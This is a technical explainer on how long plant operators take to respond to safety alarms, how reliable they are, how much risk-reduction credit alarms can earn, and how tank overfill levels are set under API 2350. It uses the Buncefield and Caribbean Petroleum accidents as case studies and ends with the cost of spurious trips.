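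In its method for assessing control-room staffing, HSE (2001) looks for operators who regularly practise major-hazard scenarios through simulator exercises, physical walk-throughs or desk-top discussions. These exercises test different parts of the response. A desk-top discussion may reveal that nobody knows which valve to close. A timed walk-through can reveal that the route includes a locked gate or that the valve takes forty turns. A simulator is best for timing the earlier steps, because the operator has to pick out the alarm and work out its cause while the rest of the plant is also malfunctioning.

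*Can Your Operators Respond Quickly Enough to Safety Alarms?* stresses that a site has to define and validate both the action and its timing, so an operator who closes the wrong valve fails the validation even if they do it in four minutes.

The slowest results deserve more attention than the average. If five crews took 9, 10, 11, 12 and 18 minutes to deal with the blocked outlet, their average would match the 12 minutes in the design, but the slowest crew would miss the 15-minute deadline and the trip would act first. The site could find out what delayed that crew, or lower the alarm set point to 75 percent, which would give the crew 2 minutes to spare.

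Even good trial results are probably optimistic, because people taking part in an exercise expect something to go wrong. ONR therefore wants the estimate to include time for operators to finish what they are doing and orient themselves, and to allow for other tasks they must do at the same time. It also recommends testing how sensitive the result is to delay. In the compressor example, a response that starts 2 minutes late still finishes before the trip, but one that starts 4 minutes late does not.

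## How often operators respond in time

A plant that counts an operator as a protection layer needs to know how often the operator will fail, as well as how long a response takes. A crew is less likely to fail when it has more time. Engineers describe this relationship with a time-reliability curve, which gives the chance that a crew has still not diagnosed an event by a given minute.

### Time-reliability curves

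The best-known curve comes from Guttmann and Swain's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a 1983 report by Sandia National Laboratories for the NRC. Analysts usually quote its nominal curve, for ordinary conditions, as a 1 in 10 chance that operators have not diagnosed the problem after 10 minutes and a 1 in 1,000 chance after 30. On those figures, the chance of failure falls about tenfold with each extra ten minutes.

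A curve of this kind reflects how much crews differ in speed:

chance of failure = chance that the time needed exceeds the time available

Suppose half of all crews diagnose a certain event within 8 minutes, and the times follow a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The table compares two invented cases that differ only in how slow the slower crews are:

| Time available | Failures if one crew in six takes over 13 minutes | Failures if one crew in six takes over 16 minutes |
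|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 33% | 37% |
| 20 minutes | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| 30 minutes | 0.4% | 3% |

The two cases are almost the same at 10 minutes but differ sevenfold at 30. The long end of the curve depends on a few very slow crews, and a site that times five crews will probably not see one. The site might need 200 trials to observe the difference at 30 minutes directly, and would expect about one failure in the first case and six in the second.

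The handbook's curve also has a fixed time scale, although some events are much harder to diagnose than others. A later method called SPAR-H instead compares the time available with the time that the particular diagnosis normally takes. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the NRC, include its worksheet, which gives these values when all other conditions are normal:

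| Time available for diagnosis | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Too little | 1 |
| About two-thirds of the normal time | 0.1 |
| The normal time | 0.01 |
| Up to twice the normal time, and over 30 minutes | 0.001 |
| More than twice the normal time, and over 30 minutes | 0.0001 |

A crew with 35 minutes to diagnose an event would therefore have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing if the diagnosis normally takes 20 minutes, and a 1 in 10 chance if it normally takes about 50.

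The analyst then multiplies the result by factors for other conditions. High stress doubles the chance of failure, and poor displays multiply it by ten. A crew with the normal amount of time but high stress and poor displays would fail 0.01 × 2 × 10 = 0.2 of the time, or once in five attempts. Misleading displays alone would multiply the chance by 50, so improving the display may help more than giving the crew extra minutes.

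### Where the figures come from

Little measured data supports these powers of ten. The handbook's method combines expert judgement with sparse data, much of it from the 1960s and from outside the nuclear industry. A presentation by the safety consultancy Jensen Hughes (2020) says the method's time-reliability curve is "wildly speculative" by the method's own account. But the consultancy says the handbook's figures for carrying out tasks, as opposed to diagnosing problems, work well for many nuclear scenarios.

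Better data have been hard to get. *Guidance on Quantified Human Reliability Analysis (QHRA)*, from Britain's Energy Institute, describes how analysts in the 1960s treated a person like any other component and tried to build databases of human error. The effort faded, mainly because people make choices and their surroundings strongly affect how they perform. Someone who gets a simple task wrong once in 10,000 attempts in a laboratory could get it wrong once in ten under stress or distraction. Companies may also have been unwilling to publish data on poor performance.

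Analysts turned instead to methods that adjust a basic error probability by judgement. A review for HSE covered 72 methods and listed 17 as potentially useful to the regulator. None of the methods has been conclusively validated, according to the guidance. Most also assume that adverse conditions do not interact, although an inexperienced operator who is short of time probably does worse than the two separate adjustments imply.

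Simulator studies can check the figures, but not all of them test diagnosis. One NRC report compared a shortened version of the handbook's method with operators' performance in simulator examinations. The comparison covered only operators' actions after diagnosis, so it could not show whether the diagnosis curve was right.

The NRC now acknowledges that many conventional methods lack a strong data basis, and that the resulting uncertainty is sometimes large enough to affect its decisions. It developed a new family of methods, IDHEAS, to improve on them. One of these still relies on the probability that operators need more time than they have. The NRC paid a national laboratory to evaluate ways to estimate that probability, and the laboratory's study included a small exercise to collect experts' judgements.

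A time-reliability curve is useful for comparing designs, such as an alarm that gives operators 10 minutes to respond with one that gives them 30. It is weak evidence that a particular crew will fail only once in 1,000 events, because no plant has enough similar emergencies to measure that rate.

### How much credit an alarm can earn

Process plants avoid much of this uncertainty by using a rough limit. They usually credit an alarm and the operator's response with reducing risk by a factor of no more than 10, which assumes that the two together fail at least one time in ten. The non-binding guidance in part 2 of IEC 61511 lets a plant claim up to that factor without following the standard. The plant should still document the required response, show that the operator has time for it and train the operator to carry it out.

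exida's *Saved by the Bell* (2009) sets out a simple way to choose the operator's failure probability, taken from a 2002 textbook that Marszal co-wrote:

| Type of response | Conditions | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Clear indications, a trained operator who is always watching the process, and more than 20 minutes to shut it down | 0.1 |
| Drilled | All of the above, plus written procedures practised until the response is automatic | 0.01 |
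| Unreliable | Any condition for a normal response is missing | 1 |

An operator who has 15 minutes instead of 20 gets no partial credit. The rule is crude, since some operators would succeed, but it stops a design team from arguing for a favourable failure probability between 0.1 and 1. exida says process plants rarely achieve the drilled response.

*Getting the most from your safety alarms*, by Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands, quotes a table of typical failure probabilities from part 3 of IEC 61511. The table gives 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm. For human performance in general, it gives 0.01 to 0.0001 for a trained person without stress and 0.5 to 1 for a person under stress. An analyst can therefore use the table to support almost any claim. The Energy Institute's guidance warns against copying such values without considering local conditions, and a review for HSE found real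 analyses that had copied them this way.

Company policies vary just as widely. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), which surveyed more than 200 safety practitioners, describes some companies that give alarms no credit for reducing risk and others that credit them with reducing it by a factor of up to 100.

Fialkowski and colleagues think a factor of 100 is possible for a few alarms with their own dedicated displays. Their examples are a light outside a shed that may contain a deadly atmosphere and a horn that signals an evacuation because of toxic gas. Both call for a simple response that needs no diagnosis. But people stop believing an alarm that is often false, and Fialkowski and colleagues say the response falls towards zero as the share of false alarms rises towards half. A trip does not have this weakness, because the valve still closes after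 repeated false signals.

The equipment can fail too. At BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people, important level alarms did not warn the operators. If an operator fails on one alarm in ten, and the sensor, alarm and valve together fail on one occasion in 50, then:

chance that the whole response fails = 1 − (0.9 × 0.98) = 0.118

The alarm then reduces risk by a factor of 8.5. For a factor of 10 with this equipment, the operator could fail on no more than about 8 percent of alarms. Even a perfect operator could not reach a factor of 100, because the equipment alone fails twice as often as that factor allows.

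### Can a person be part of a safety instrumented function?

If a plant claims more than a factor of 10, part 2 of IEC 61511 says the whole response, including the person's part in it, must comply with the standard. HSE follows this division and gives the two kinds of alarm their own names:

| HSE's class | Risk reduction claimed | How HSE treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Low integrity safety instrumented alarm function | Up to 10 | A highly managed alarm |
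| Safety instrumented alarm function | More than 10 | A highly managed alarm that is also a safety instrumented system |

HSE says IEC 61511 allows an operator to be part of a safety instrumented system. Its guidance gives no figure for how reliable an operator is, so the company has to justify its own.

Marszal thinks an alarm that relies on an operator is outside the standard. In an episode of Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*, he describes an operator who sees a critical alarm, checks a measurement and presses a button that closes a valve. The standard defines an instrumented system as one made up of sensors, logic solvers and final elements. Marszal takes this to mean a complete automatic loop, so he would manage the operator's alarm under ISA's alarm standards instead. He also sees no need for the SIL-rated alarm panels that some manufacturers sell.

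He estimates that 99 percent of practitioners agree that the standard applies to complete automatic loops. He also says that committee members argue fiercely about the question and that many people will disagree with him.

The wording favours HSE. The definition does not include the word "automatic", and Marszal acknowledges that a note to it lists alarms among the functions of an instrumented system. Part 1, as the Energy Institute's guidance quotes it, requires the failure calculation for each safety instrumented function to include the chance of a dangerous failure in "any human response". That requirement would be odd if no such function could include a person.

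Marszal's position is easier to defend as engineering advice. Calculations of hardware failure rely on tested components, while an operator's 1 in 100 chance of failure is usually a judgement, and buying a SIL-rated alarm panel does not improve that figure. For claims of risk reduction up to a factor of 10, the disagreement has little practical effect, because neither view requires compliance with the standard. Above 10, HSE would require the company to meet the full standard, and Marszal would not.

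A company may have a good reason to keep a person in the loop. The Energy Institute's guidance gives the example of an automatic response that would itself create a greater risk. But if an automatic trip is safe and practicable, the company can use one and avoid having to prove that an operator will succeed 99 times in 100.

### Alarm floods

The credit for an operator assumes that the operator can find the important alarm among the others. At Milford Haven, there were 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. If reading and dismissing each alarm took 10 seconds, handling them all would have taken 46 minutes of attention, and the two operators had 22 minutes between them.

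HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the excessive number of alarms as one of several failings. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, and the screens did not give operators the process overview they needed. To diagnose the problem correctly, they had to notice that the valve indication was wrong while new alarms kept arriving. Fewer alarms would have given them a better chance, but the indication would still have been wrong. HSE also criticises attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

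ISA's alarm standard, first issued in 2009, suggests limits for the number of alarms that one operator receives:

| Measure | Very likely to be acceptable | Maximum manageable |
|---|---|---|
| Average per day | about 150 | about 300 |
| Average per hour | about 6 | about 12 |
| Average per 10 minutes | about 1 | about 2 |

At six alarms an hour, an operator has ten minutes for each one, including time to check that the action worked. The standard also sets a target of less than 1 percent of the time for alarm floods, in which an operator receives more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes. If the two operators at Milford Haven shared the alarms equally, each received them at about 12 times the flood threshold.

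Many plants were far from these targets when ISA introduced them. exida wrote in 2009 that operators in many control rooms received an alarm every minute, five times the maximum manageable rate. Some of these alarms were easy to prevent. Many unnecessary alarms occur when a measurement hovers around the alarm's set point, repeatedly triggering and clearing the alarm. In a study exida cites, adding short delays before alarms sounded or cleared and changing other settings cut the number of alarms in each ten-minute period by 45 to 90 percent.

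Fialkowski and colleagues use the same measurements to decide whether a plant can count an alarm as reducing risk. More than 12 alarms an hour, or alarm floods more than 5 percent of the time, suggest that the operator is under stress, and the plant should perhaps claim no risk reduction from any alarm. They say the same may apply if the plant does not measure its alarm rates.

Meeting the targets does not show that an operator can cope with an emergency. An operator who receives five alarms an hour gets 3,600 in 30 days. If that operator also received 275 alarms in 11 minutes, as the two operators at Milford Haven did, the average would rise only to 5.4 an hour. The flood would affect at most three of the month's 4,320 ten-minute periods, or 0.07 percent, so the plant would still comfortably meet both targets.

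Alarm floods usually happen during major upsets, when an operator is also most likely to need a safety alarm. exida recommends suppressing alarms that don't help in a given situation. When a distillation column shuts down, for example, dozens of low-temperature and low-pressure alarms are expected, and the operator needs to see only the few that affect the diagnosis or the response. Plant staff have to choose these in advance, because nobody has time to sort through the alarms during the upset.

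### The same hazard with three safeguards

The separator upstream of a compressor, from the discussion of alarm set points, shows how much the choice of safeguard matters. Suppose its outlet blocks once in ten years and only one safeguard can keep the liquid out of the compressor. The operator's response again takes about 12 minutes. The operator's probabilities come from exida's table, and the trip is at the weak end of SIL 2:

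| Safeguard | Chance that it fails | Average time between wrecked compressors |
|---|---|---|
| Operator with 10 minutes | 1 | 10 years |
| Operator with 30 minutes | 0.1 | 100 years |
| Trip | 0.01 | 1,000 years |

The calculation assumes no protection from an operator with 10 minutes, because the response normally finishes too late. Some quick crews would succeed, but even if four in ten finished in time, the plant would lose a compressor about once in 17 years instead of once in 10, still far more often than with either alternative. The trip needs only one minute, so it works equally well with 10 minutes or 30.

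The result for 30 minutes depends heavily on which source is used for the operator's failure probability. SPAR-H would give 0.01 for diagnosis under normal conditions, because its lower values apply only to crews with more than 30 minutes. The figure usually quoted from the 1983 handbook is 0.001, which would make the operator a tenth as likely to fail as the trip.

That apparent advantage disappears when the calculation includes the operator's equipment. If the sensor, alarm and bypass valve together fail on 1 percent of occasions, the plant loses a compressor about once every 92 years using exida's figure, every 500 years using SPAR-H's and every 910 years using the handbook's. All three are worse than the trip, whose failure probability of 0.01 already includes its equipment. The SPAR-H and handbook figures also understate the risk because they cover only diagnosis, and the operator's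 colleague could still open the wrong valve.

Alarm floods reduce the benefit further. Suppose one blockage in five happens during a flood, when the operator misses the alarm completely. Using exida's 0.1 for the other four, and leaving equipment failures aside, the average chance of failure is:

(0.8 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 1) = 0.28

The plant would then lose a compressor about once in 36 years instead of once in 100. Even if training eliminated every operator failure in quiet conditions, the plant would still lose one once in 50 years because of failures during alarm floods.

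If the trip backs up the operator, as in the original example, the compressor would be wrecked once in 10,000 years, assuming independent equipment and no alarm floods. With the same share of floods, it would be wrecked about once in 3,600 years, because only the trip would protect it during a flood.

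## Setting tank overfill levels by response time

A large fuel tank takes hours to fill, and its level usually rises at a fairly steady rate. A site can therefore convert the time its operators need to respond into a height and set the alarm that far below the overflow point. Standard 2350 from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's trade association, sets out how to do this. API published the fifth edition in 2020 and reaffirmed it in 2025.

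The standard covers aboveground tanks that hold more than 5,000 litres of petrol or another flammable petroleum liquid. It excludes pressure vessels, liquefied gas tanks and tanks filled only by trucks or rail cars. Many of the tanks it covers receive fuel from a pipeline or a ship, so the operator at the tank may have to ask another company to stop the flow.

### Four levels in the tank

Emerson's *The Complete Guide to API 2350, 5th Ed*, written by a company that makes tank gauges, describes the levels a site has to define. From the lowest to the highest, they are:

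| Level | Meaning | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum working | The highest level to which the site may routinely fill the tank | Filling normally stops |
| High-high | The alarm set point | An operator must stop the filling immediately |
| Automatic shutoff | The trip set point, if the tank has a trip | The trip stops the filling |
| Critical high | The highest level the liquid can reach without overflowing or damaging the tank | The site starts its emergency response |

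Critical high may be well below the rim. In a tank with a roof that floats on the fuel, for example, the site has to allow for the roof's thickness.

The high-high alarm is the only alarm the standard requires, although most sites also have a lower one. Operators may not use the high-high alarm or the automatic shutoff to end ordinary deliveries. Both are for when someone has failed to stop a delivery at the maximum working level.

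A site has to review its levels at least every five years and after any change that could affect them, such as a higher flow rate, a new roof seal or a reduction in staff.

### Tank categories and default times

The time an operator gets depends on the tank's instruments. API sorts tanks into four categories and gives each a default response time, which a site must use until it has established its own:

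| Category | Level gauge | High-high alarm | Attendance during filling | Default time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automatic gauge | Not required | Staff watch continuously for the first and last hour and check hourly in between | 60 minutes |
| 1 | Gauge with a local display | Optional | Same as category 0 | 45 minutes |
| 2 | Gauge that sends the level to a control centre | Uses the same gauge | Staff are present for at least the first and last 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
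| 3 | Same as category 2 | Has its own sensor | Nobody need be on site if a person or computer monitors the filling continuously | 15 minutes |

On a category 0 tank, the only protection against overfilling is to order less fuel than the tank has room for. Safety rules may forbid measuring the level by hand during filling and for 30 minutes afterwards. A category 1 tank is suitable only if the operator can concentrate on one delivery. On a category 2 tank, a single gauge failure can disable both the level reading and the alarm. Category 3 tanks avoid this with a separate alarm sensor.

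The times get shorter as the instruments improve, presumably because an operator with better information can act sooner. Emerson gives no measurements to support them, so they are best read as cautious starting points.

A site may shorten its default only if it validates the actual response time, meaning how long operators take to stop the filling after the alarm, not how long they have. The main text of Emerson's guide refers to the time needed "under most operating conditions", but its checklist asks for the worst case. The worst case is safer, because a level based on typical conditions would be too high on a busy night.

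### A tank 40 metres across

The distance between the high-high alarm and critical high follows from the flow rate and the size of the tank:

distance = maximum flow rate × response time ÷ area of the liquid surface

Take a tank 40 metres across that fills at 1,000 cubic metres an hour. Its surface area is π × 20², or about 1,257 square metres, so the level rises by 0.80 metres an hour, or about 13 millimetres a minute. The default times then give these results:

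| Category | Default time | Alarm's distance below critical high | Capacity above the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 minutes | 0.80 m | 1,000 m³ |
| 1 | 45 minutes | 0.60 m | 750 m³ |
| 2 | 30 minutes | 0.40 m | 500 m³ |
| 3 | 15 minutes | 0.20 m | 250 m³ |

The site cannot use the capacity in the last column for storage. If critical high is at 15 metres, the tank could hold about 18,850 cubic metres. A category 0 site loses 5.3 percent of that, compared with 1.3 percent for a category 3 site.

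The lost volume is the flow rate multiplied by the response time, so it does not depend on the tank's width. In a tank 20 metres across, the level would rise four times as fast and a category 3 alarm would have to be 0.80 metres below critical high. The volume between the alarm and critical high would still be 250 cubic metres, which is a much larger share of a small tank's capacity.

The maximum working level is lower still, because the standard requires another response time between it and the high-high alarm. If the category 3 site allows 15 minutes here too, it has to stop routine filling 0.40 metres below critical high, which doubles the unused capacity to 500 cubic metres.

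### Gaining capacity

A site with a category 2 tank could run timed trials of its operators' response. If the trials supported a response time of 15 minutes instead of the default 30, the site could raise the alarm from 0.40 to 0.20 metres below critical high and gain 250 cubic metres of usable capacity, or about 17 for each minute saved.

A faster response can add only so much capacity, because the alarm must always stay at least three inches (about 75 millimetres) below critical high. The level in this tank takes between five and six minutes to rise three inches, so validating a four-minute response would gain no more capacity than validating a five-minute one. A short response time may also mean that the operator gets no credit for reducing risk, as under exida's 20-minute rule.

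Filling a tank more slowly increases its usable capacity, as responding faster does. Reducing the flow rate from 1,000 to 500 cubic metres an hour cuts the space needed for a 30-minute response from 500 cubic metres to 250. But a delivery of 10,000 cubic metres would then take 20 hours instead of 10. Slowing down only for the last 1,000 cubic metres would add one hour. The standard bases the levels on the maximum flow rate, so the site would need a reliable way to prevent full flow near the top of the tank.

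An unexpected increase in flow leaves less time to respond. If the flow into the category 3 tank rose to 1,500 cubic metres an hour, the 250 cubic metres of space above the alarm level would fill in 10 minutes instead of 15. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) therefore says that alarm levels should take account of both pumping rates and response times.

### Adding an automatic shutoff

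An automatic trip must also be set at least 75 millimetres below critical high, and lower if it needs more time than that distance allows. On the example tank, 75 millimetres allows between five and six minutes to detect the level and close the valve. A trip that needs only two minutes must still be set at least 75 millimetres below critical high. If it needs ten minutes, perhaps because the valve has to close gently to avoid a pressure surge in the pipeline, it has to be set 130 millimetres below.

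The operator's response time has to end at the shutoff level instead of at critical high. With a two-minute trip and 15 minutes for each operator response, the levels are:

| Level | Distance below critical high | Time until overflow at full flow | Capacity above the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum working | 0.47 m | 36 minutes | 594 m³ |
| High-high alarm | 0.27 m | 21 minutes | 344 m³ |
| Automatic shutoff | 0.075 m | 6 minutes | 94 m³ |

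The shutoff reduces capacity by 94 cubic metres because every level below it has to move down. A site could keep that capacity by leaving its alarm at 0.20 metres when it added the shutoff, but its operators would have only nine minutes before the shutoff acted. Operators with a validated response time of 15 minutes would regularly be too late, and the shutoff would stop the filling instead.

Emerson's checklist could lead a site into this mistake because it gives the default times as the intervals between the high-high alarm and critical high, without mentioning the shutoff. The guide's table of default times is better to follow because it ends them at the shutoff if there is one.

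### Buncefield, 2005

Levels set by response time are useful only if something detects that the fuel has reached them, and nothing did at the Buncefield oil depot north of London. The official account of the accident is *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority (HSE and the Environment Agency, which jointly regulate major accident hazards in England).

At 18:50 on 10 December 2005, petrol began to flow into Tank 912, which could hold 6,000 cubic metres. The gauge stuck at 03:05 the next morning, so the level on the control room display stopped rising while the tank kept filling. The gauge's three high-level alarms could not sound because they used the same false reading.

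The tank also had an independent high-level switch, which should have sounded a final alarm and closed the valves on the incoming pipelines, but it failed too. The switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in its working position. The supplier had not explained this, and the contractor who installed the switch did not fit the padlock, apparently thinking it was only there to prevent tampering.

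Petrol started to spill from vents in the roof at 05:37. There was no wind, and a cloud of vapour spread until it was about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and passers-by noticed it and alerted the staff. Somebody pressed the fire alarm button at 06:01, which started a water pump. A spark from the pump probably set off the explosion that followed almost immediately. By then more than 250 cubic metres of petrol had escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody. The fire spread to more than 20 tanks and burned for five days.

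The tank took 152 minutes to overflow after the gauge stuck. That is more than twice API's longest default time, but the supervisors did not know they needed to respond. At the earlier flow rate of 550 cubic metres an hour, about 1,400 cubic metres entered the tank without changing the reading. The gauging system could not raise an alarm when the level and the filling data disagreed, although later versions could.

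The supervisors had little chance of noticing the discrepancy. They had no direct reading of the flow in this pipeline, which another site controlled. Their one screen could show only one tank fully at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was behind several others. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. A space of 275 cubic metres above an alarm would fill in 30 minutes at the first rate but only 18 at the second.

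Even a working alarm might not have led to a quick response. The screen had an emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it to the valves. A supervisor could stop this pipeline only by telephoning another terminal or using a call point on the neighbouring site. A validation exercise would have included that telephone call and would probably have shown that the button did not work.

Supervisors also routinely used the gauge's alarms as the signal to stop filling, and sometimes let the level pass the highest alarm when storage was short. API's ban on using the high-high alarm for ordinary deliveries addresses this habit. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, so operators who waited for its alarms were relying on equipment they had good reason to distrust.

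By API's current definitions, the tank had category 3 equipment plus an automatic shutoff, the most protection the categories describe. But the final alarm and the shutoff depended on the same switch, and a single missing padlock disabled both, so an analyst could not have counted them as two protection layers.

### Caribbean Petroleum, 2009

Caribbean Petroleum's fuel terminal at Bayamón in Puerto Rico had neither an independent alarm nor an automatic shutoff. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that cannot make regulations, investigated the overflow there. Its report, *Caribbean Petroleum Tank Terminal Explosion and Multiple Tank Fires* (2015), describes how operators unloaded petrol from a tanker ship into several tanks in turn.

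The gauge on Tank 409 should have sent its reading to a computer, but the transmitter was out of service. An operator walked to the tank every hour, read the dial on its side and reported the level to a supervisor, who worked out by hand when the tank would be full. On the night of 22 October 2009, events followed this order:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22:00 | Operators fully open the valve to Tank 409, and the supervisor estimates that it will be full at 01:00 |
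| 23:00 | The supervisor takes a new reading and again estimates 01:00 |
| About 23:57 | The tank begins to overflow |
| 00:00 | An operator on the hourly round finds a cloud of vapour and asks the dock to stop the flow |
| 00:23 | The vapour ignites |

The start time of the overflow is approximate. The CSB estimated that 4,618 barrels (about 734 cubic metres) escaped, which would take about 26 minutes at a flow of roughly 10,500 barrels (1,670 cubic metres) an hour. If the ship stopped pumping before the vapour ignited, the overflow must have begun more than 26 minutes before ignition.

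The explosion damaged about 300 homes and businesses up to two kilometres away, and 17 of the site's 48 tanks burned. According to a later CSB memo, nobody died and three people off the site had minor injuries.

At 23:00 the supervisor thought two hours remained, but the tank was less than an hour from overflowing. If the gauge was right, petrol must have been entering at more than twice the rate the supervisor assumed. CSB could not determine the cause, but it suspected a faulty gauge, unmeasured changes in flow or a failure of the tank's floating roof, which the explosion destroyed. Operators also often left the next tank's valve slightly open because it was hard to open against full pressure, and this made the flow into each tank difficult to calculate.

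API's attendance rules might not have prevented the overflow. For a tank without remote monitoring, they require staff to watch continuously during the last hour of filling. The supervisor's estimate put the start of that hour at midnight, about three minutes after the petrol started to spill. The operators' own practice was to go to a tank 10 to 30 minutes before it was due to be full, so they would have arrived after the explosion. Both the rules and the practice depend on a good estimate of when filling will end.

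An independent alarm does not depend on that estimate. If it had been set to sound 15 minutes before overflow at the ship's pumping rate, it would have sounded at about 23:42. An operator would then have had to radio a colleague at the dock, who would have asked the ship to stop pumping. ISHN's *CSB wraps up investigation into 2009 blast at petroleum facility* quotes a CSB investigator who thought an independent alarm or an automatic shutoff would most likely have prevented the release.

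At both sites, commercial pressure discouraged staff from stopping the flow of fuel. Buncefield staff believed their company might have to pay a penalty if they slowed the pipeline. Caribbean Petroleum had to pay extra if unloading a ship ran over the agreed time, and received a refund if it finished early. Under such terms, an operator who is unsure whether an alarm is genuine may hesitate longer, and a response time measured in a drill will not include that hesitation.

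### Britain's benchmark

British regulators and the fuel industry responded to Buncefield by writing guidance together. The first full version, HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, came out in 2007. It required sites receiving fuel to have ultimate control over filling through their own systems and valves, and to leave enough space at the top of each tank for operators or automatic equipment to close the intake in time. The question of full automation went to a successor group.

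That group's report, published by HSE (2009) under the same title, made "fully automatic overfill protection to safety integrity level 1" the benchmark for large petrol tanks. The benchmark applies to standard vertical tanks that have walls over 5 metres high and fill at more than 100 cubic metres an hour. The 40-metre example tank would be well within this definition if it stored petrol.

HSE particularly emphasizes preventing overfills because it considers this the main way to prevent another such accident. A shared benchmark also means that sites with similar risks have similar protection, which was one of the aims of the earlier version.

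The benchmark allows exceptions. New sites should follow the guidance in full, but a company with an existing site may argue that full compliance is not reasonably practicable, and the company and the regulator then settle what it must do. A company may also comply with the law by other means. Unless it can justify an exception, the tank needs an automatic shutoff.

### API's risk assessment

API requires a risk assessment for every tank, and the decision to install an automatic shutoff depends on the result. The remaining risk must be acceptable to several parties, including the owner, employees, authorities and the public. If it is not, the company can install a shutoff, reduce the flow, add staff or improve the alarms. A shutoff at a new site must follow IEC 61511, while one at an existing site may instead follow an appendix to API's standard.

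In October 2015, CSB recommended a firmer rule, under which API would require automatic shutoffs on all large aboveground tanks of petrol, jet fuel and similarly flammable liquids, including those at existing sites. The shutoffs would have to be separate from the tank gauge and meet IEC 61511. CSB sent similar recommendations to federal regulators and to the bodies that write fire codes.

API's fifth edition adopted the technical requirements for shutoffs but did not make them compulsory. According to *Board Action Report* (Lyon, 2024), a memo from CSB's acting general counsel, CSB told API that it should add the requirement. API refused because, it said, shutoffs could introduce unintended hazards into processes unsuited to them, and it confirmed its refusal in writing in August 2024. CSB accepted API's position in November 2024 and closed the recommendation as an "Acceptable Alternative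 Action".

Most of the related recommendations ended in a similar way:

- **Risk assessment.** CSB had asked API for detailed guidance on assessing overfills. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* records that the fifth edition supplied it, and CSB closed this recommendation in 2021 as an acceptable action.
- **Fire code.** The 2024 International Fire Code requires refineries and fuel terminals to follow API's fifth edition. Lyon's second *Board Action Report* (2024) shows that CSB accepted this in December 2024, although the code leaves the choice of a shutoff to the risk assessment too.
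- **Federal regulation.** CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2023) closed a recommendation on automatic shutoffs and replaced it with one from a later investigation in Texas.
- **Federal advice.** The Environmental Protection Agency told CSB in October 2023 that it was drafting a safety bulletin on overfills, according to CSB's *Board Action Report* (2023).

### Which approach is stronger?

API's concern about new hazards is reasonable, because a badly designed shutoff can rupture the pipeline that feeds the tank, as Emerson explains. During a ship delivery, it can burst or disconnect the temporary hose, and a spill over water is generally worse than one inside a terminal. The terminal and the pipeline company may therefore disagree about which of them should bear the risk of an incident.

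But this is an argument for exceptions, which the British guidance already allows. The argument is also weaker for large tanks, because they fill slowly. Even with the minimum distance of 75 millimetres, a valve on the example tank could take five minutes to close and still close in time.

Cost is also a weak objection to automatic shutoffs, given that the damage to property around Buncefield came to $1.5 billion. CSB cites a 2006 US Department of Energy estimate of $12,000 to $18,000 per tank for automatic alarms and shutoffs, compared with $4,000 to $5,000 for alarms alone. A site with large hand-operated valves, as Caribbean Petroleum had, would probably pay more.

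Even a shutoff that only just meets SIL 1 would make overflows ten times rarer than they are with only an alarm and an operator, as long as it shares no equipment with the alarm. Emerson expects a future edition of API's standard to require at least SIL 2, which would make overflows at least a hundred times rarer.

A risk assessment could lead a company to the same protection, but only if the company knows how unreliable its equipment and procedures are. Caribbean Petroleum's records showed eight overfills between 1992 and 1999, and the company still relied on a single gauge. Independent auditors had examined the management systems at Buncefield, but the operations manager still did not know how often the gauge stuck. Sites like these are the least likely to assess their risk correctly, so the British benchmark is the better default.

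Requiring companies only to install a shutoff would not have prevented the Buncefield explosion, because Tank 912 already had one. The British guidance therefore also asks companies to show that the shutoff achieves SIL 1, and to maintain and test it so that it continues to.

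## Delayed trips and the cost of stopping too readily

An automatic trip can also occur when nothing is wrong. IEC 61508 classes this spurious trip as a safe failure because it normally leaves the process in its safe state, but it still does harm. *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, lists lost production, strain on equipment from the shutdown and restart, the hazards of restarting, and lost confidence in the safety system.

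IEC 61511 requires companies to specify the highest spurious trip rate they will accept for each safety function, according to The Petro Solutions' *What is the Spurious Trip?*. Lundteigen and Rausand write that the standard gives no guidance on how this rate should influence the design.

### What an unneeded shutdown costs

The cost of an unnecessary trip depends mainly on the size of the plant and how long it takes to restart. An unnecessary shutdown at a refinery or chemical plant can easily cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *Avoiding the Dreaded Shutdown* (2018) by the engineering firm Burns & McDonnell. A company can grade its trips by this cost. An example scale in Risknowlogy's *Spurious trip level (STL) versus SIL* has six levels, from €100,000 to €50 million per trip.

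Ansari, Moonis and Sheikh (2021), in *Applying Process Safety Experiences and Lessons Learnt to Achieve Improvements In Plant*, work out the time lost to a false trip at a small imaginary oil facility that produces 5,000 barrels a day. A level transmitter wrongly reads high and shuts the whole facility down. The shutdown takes 15 minutes, the decision to restart takes 30, and the restart takes another two and a half hours, mostly because workers have to go out and reset nine valves at 10 minutes each.

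Ansari and colleagues round the total to three hours, in which the facility would have produced 625 barrels, worth $37,500. The company can still sell this oil later, so they count only 25 to 75 percent of its value as a loss, or about $9,400 to $28,100 per trip.

The rate of one spurious trip in ten years from this transmitter is assumed, not measured. If each of a plant's 200 safety functions tripped falsely at that rate, the plant would have 20 spurious trips a year.

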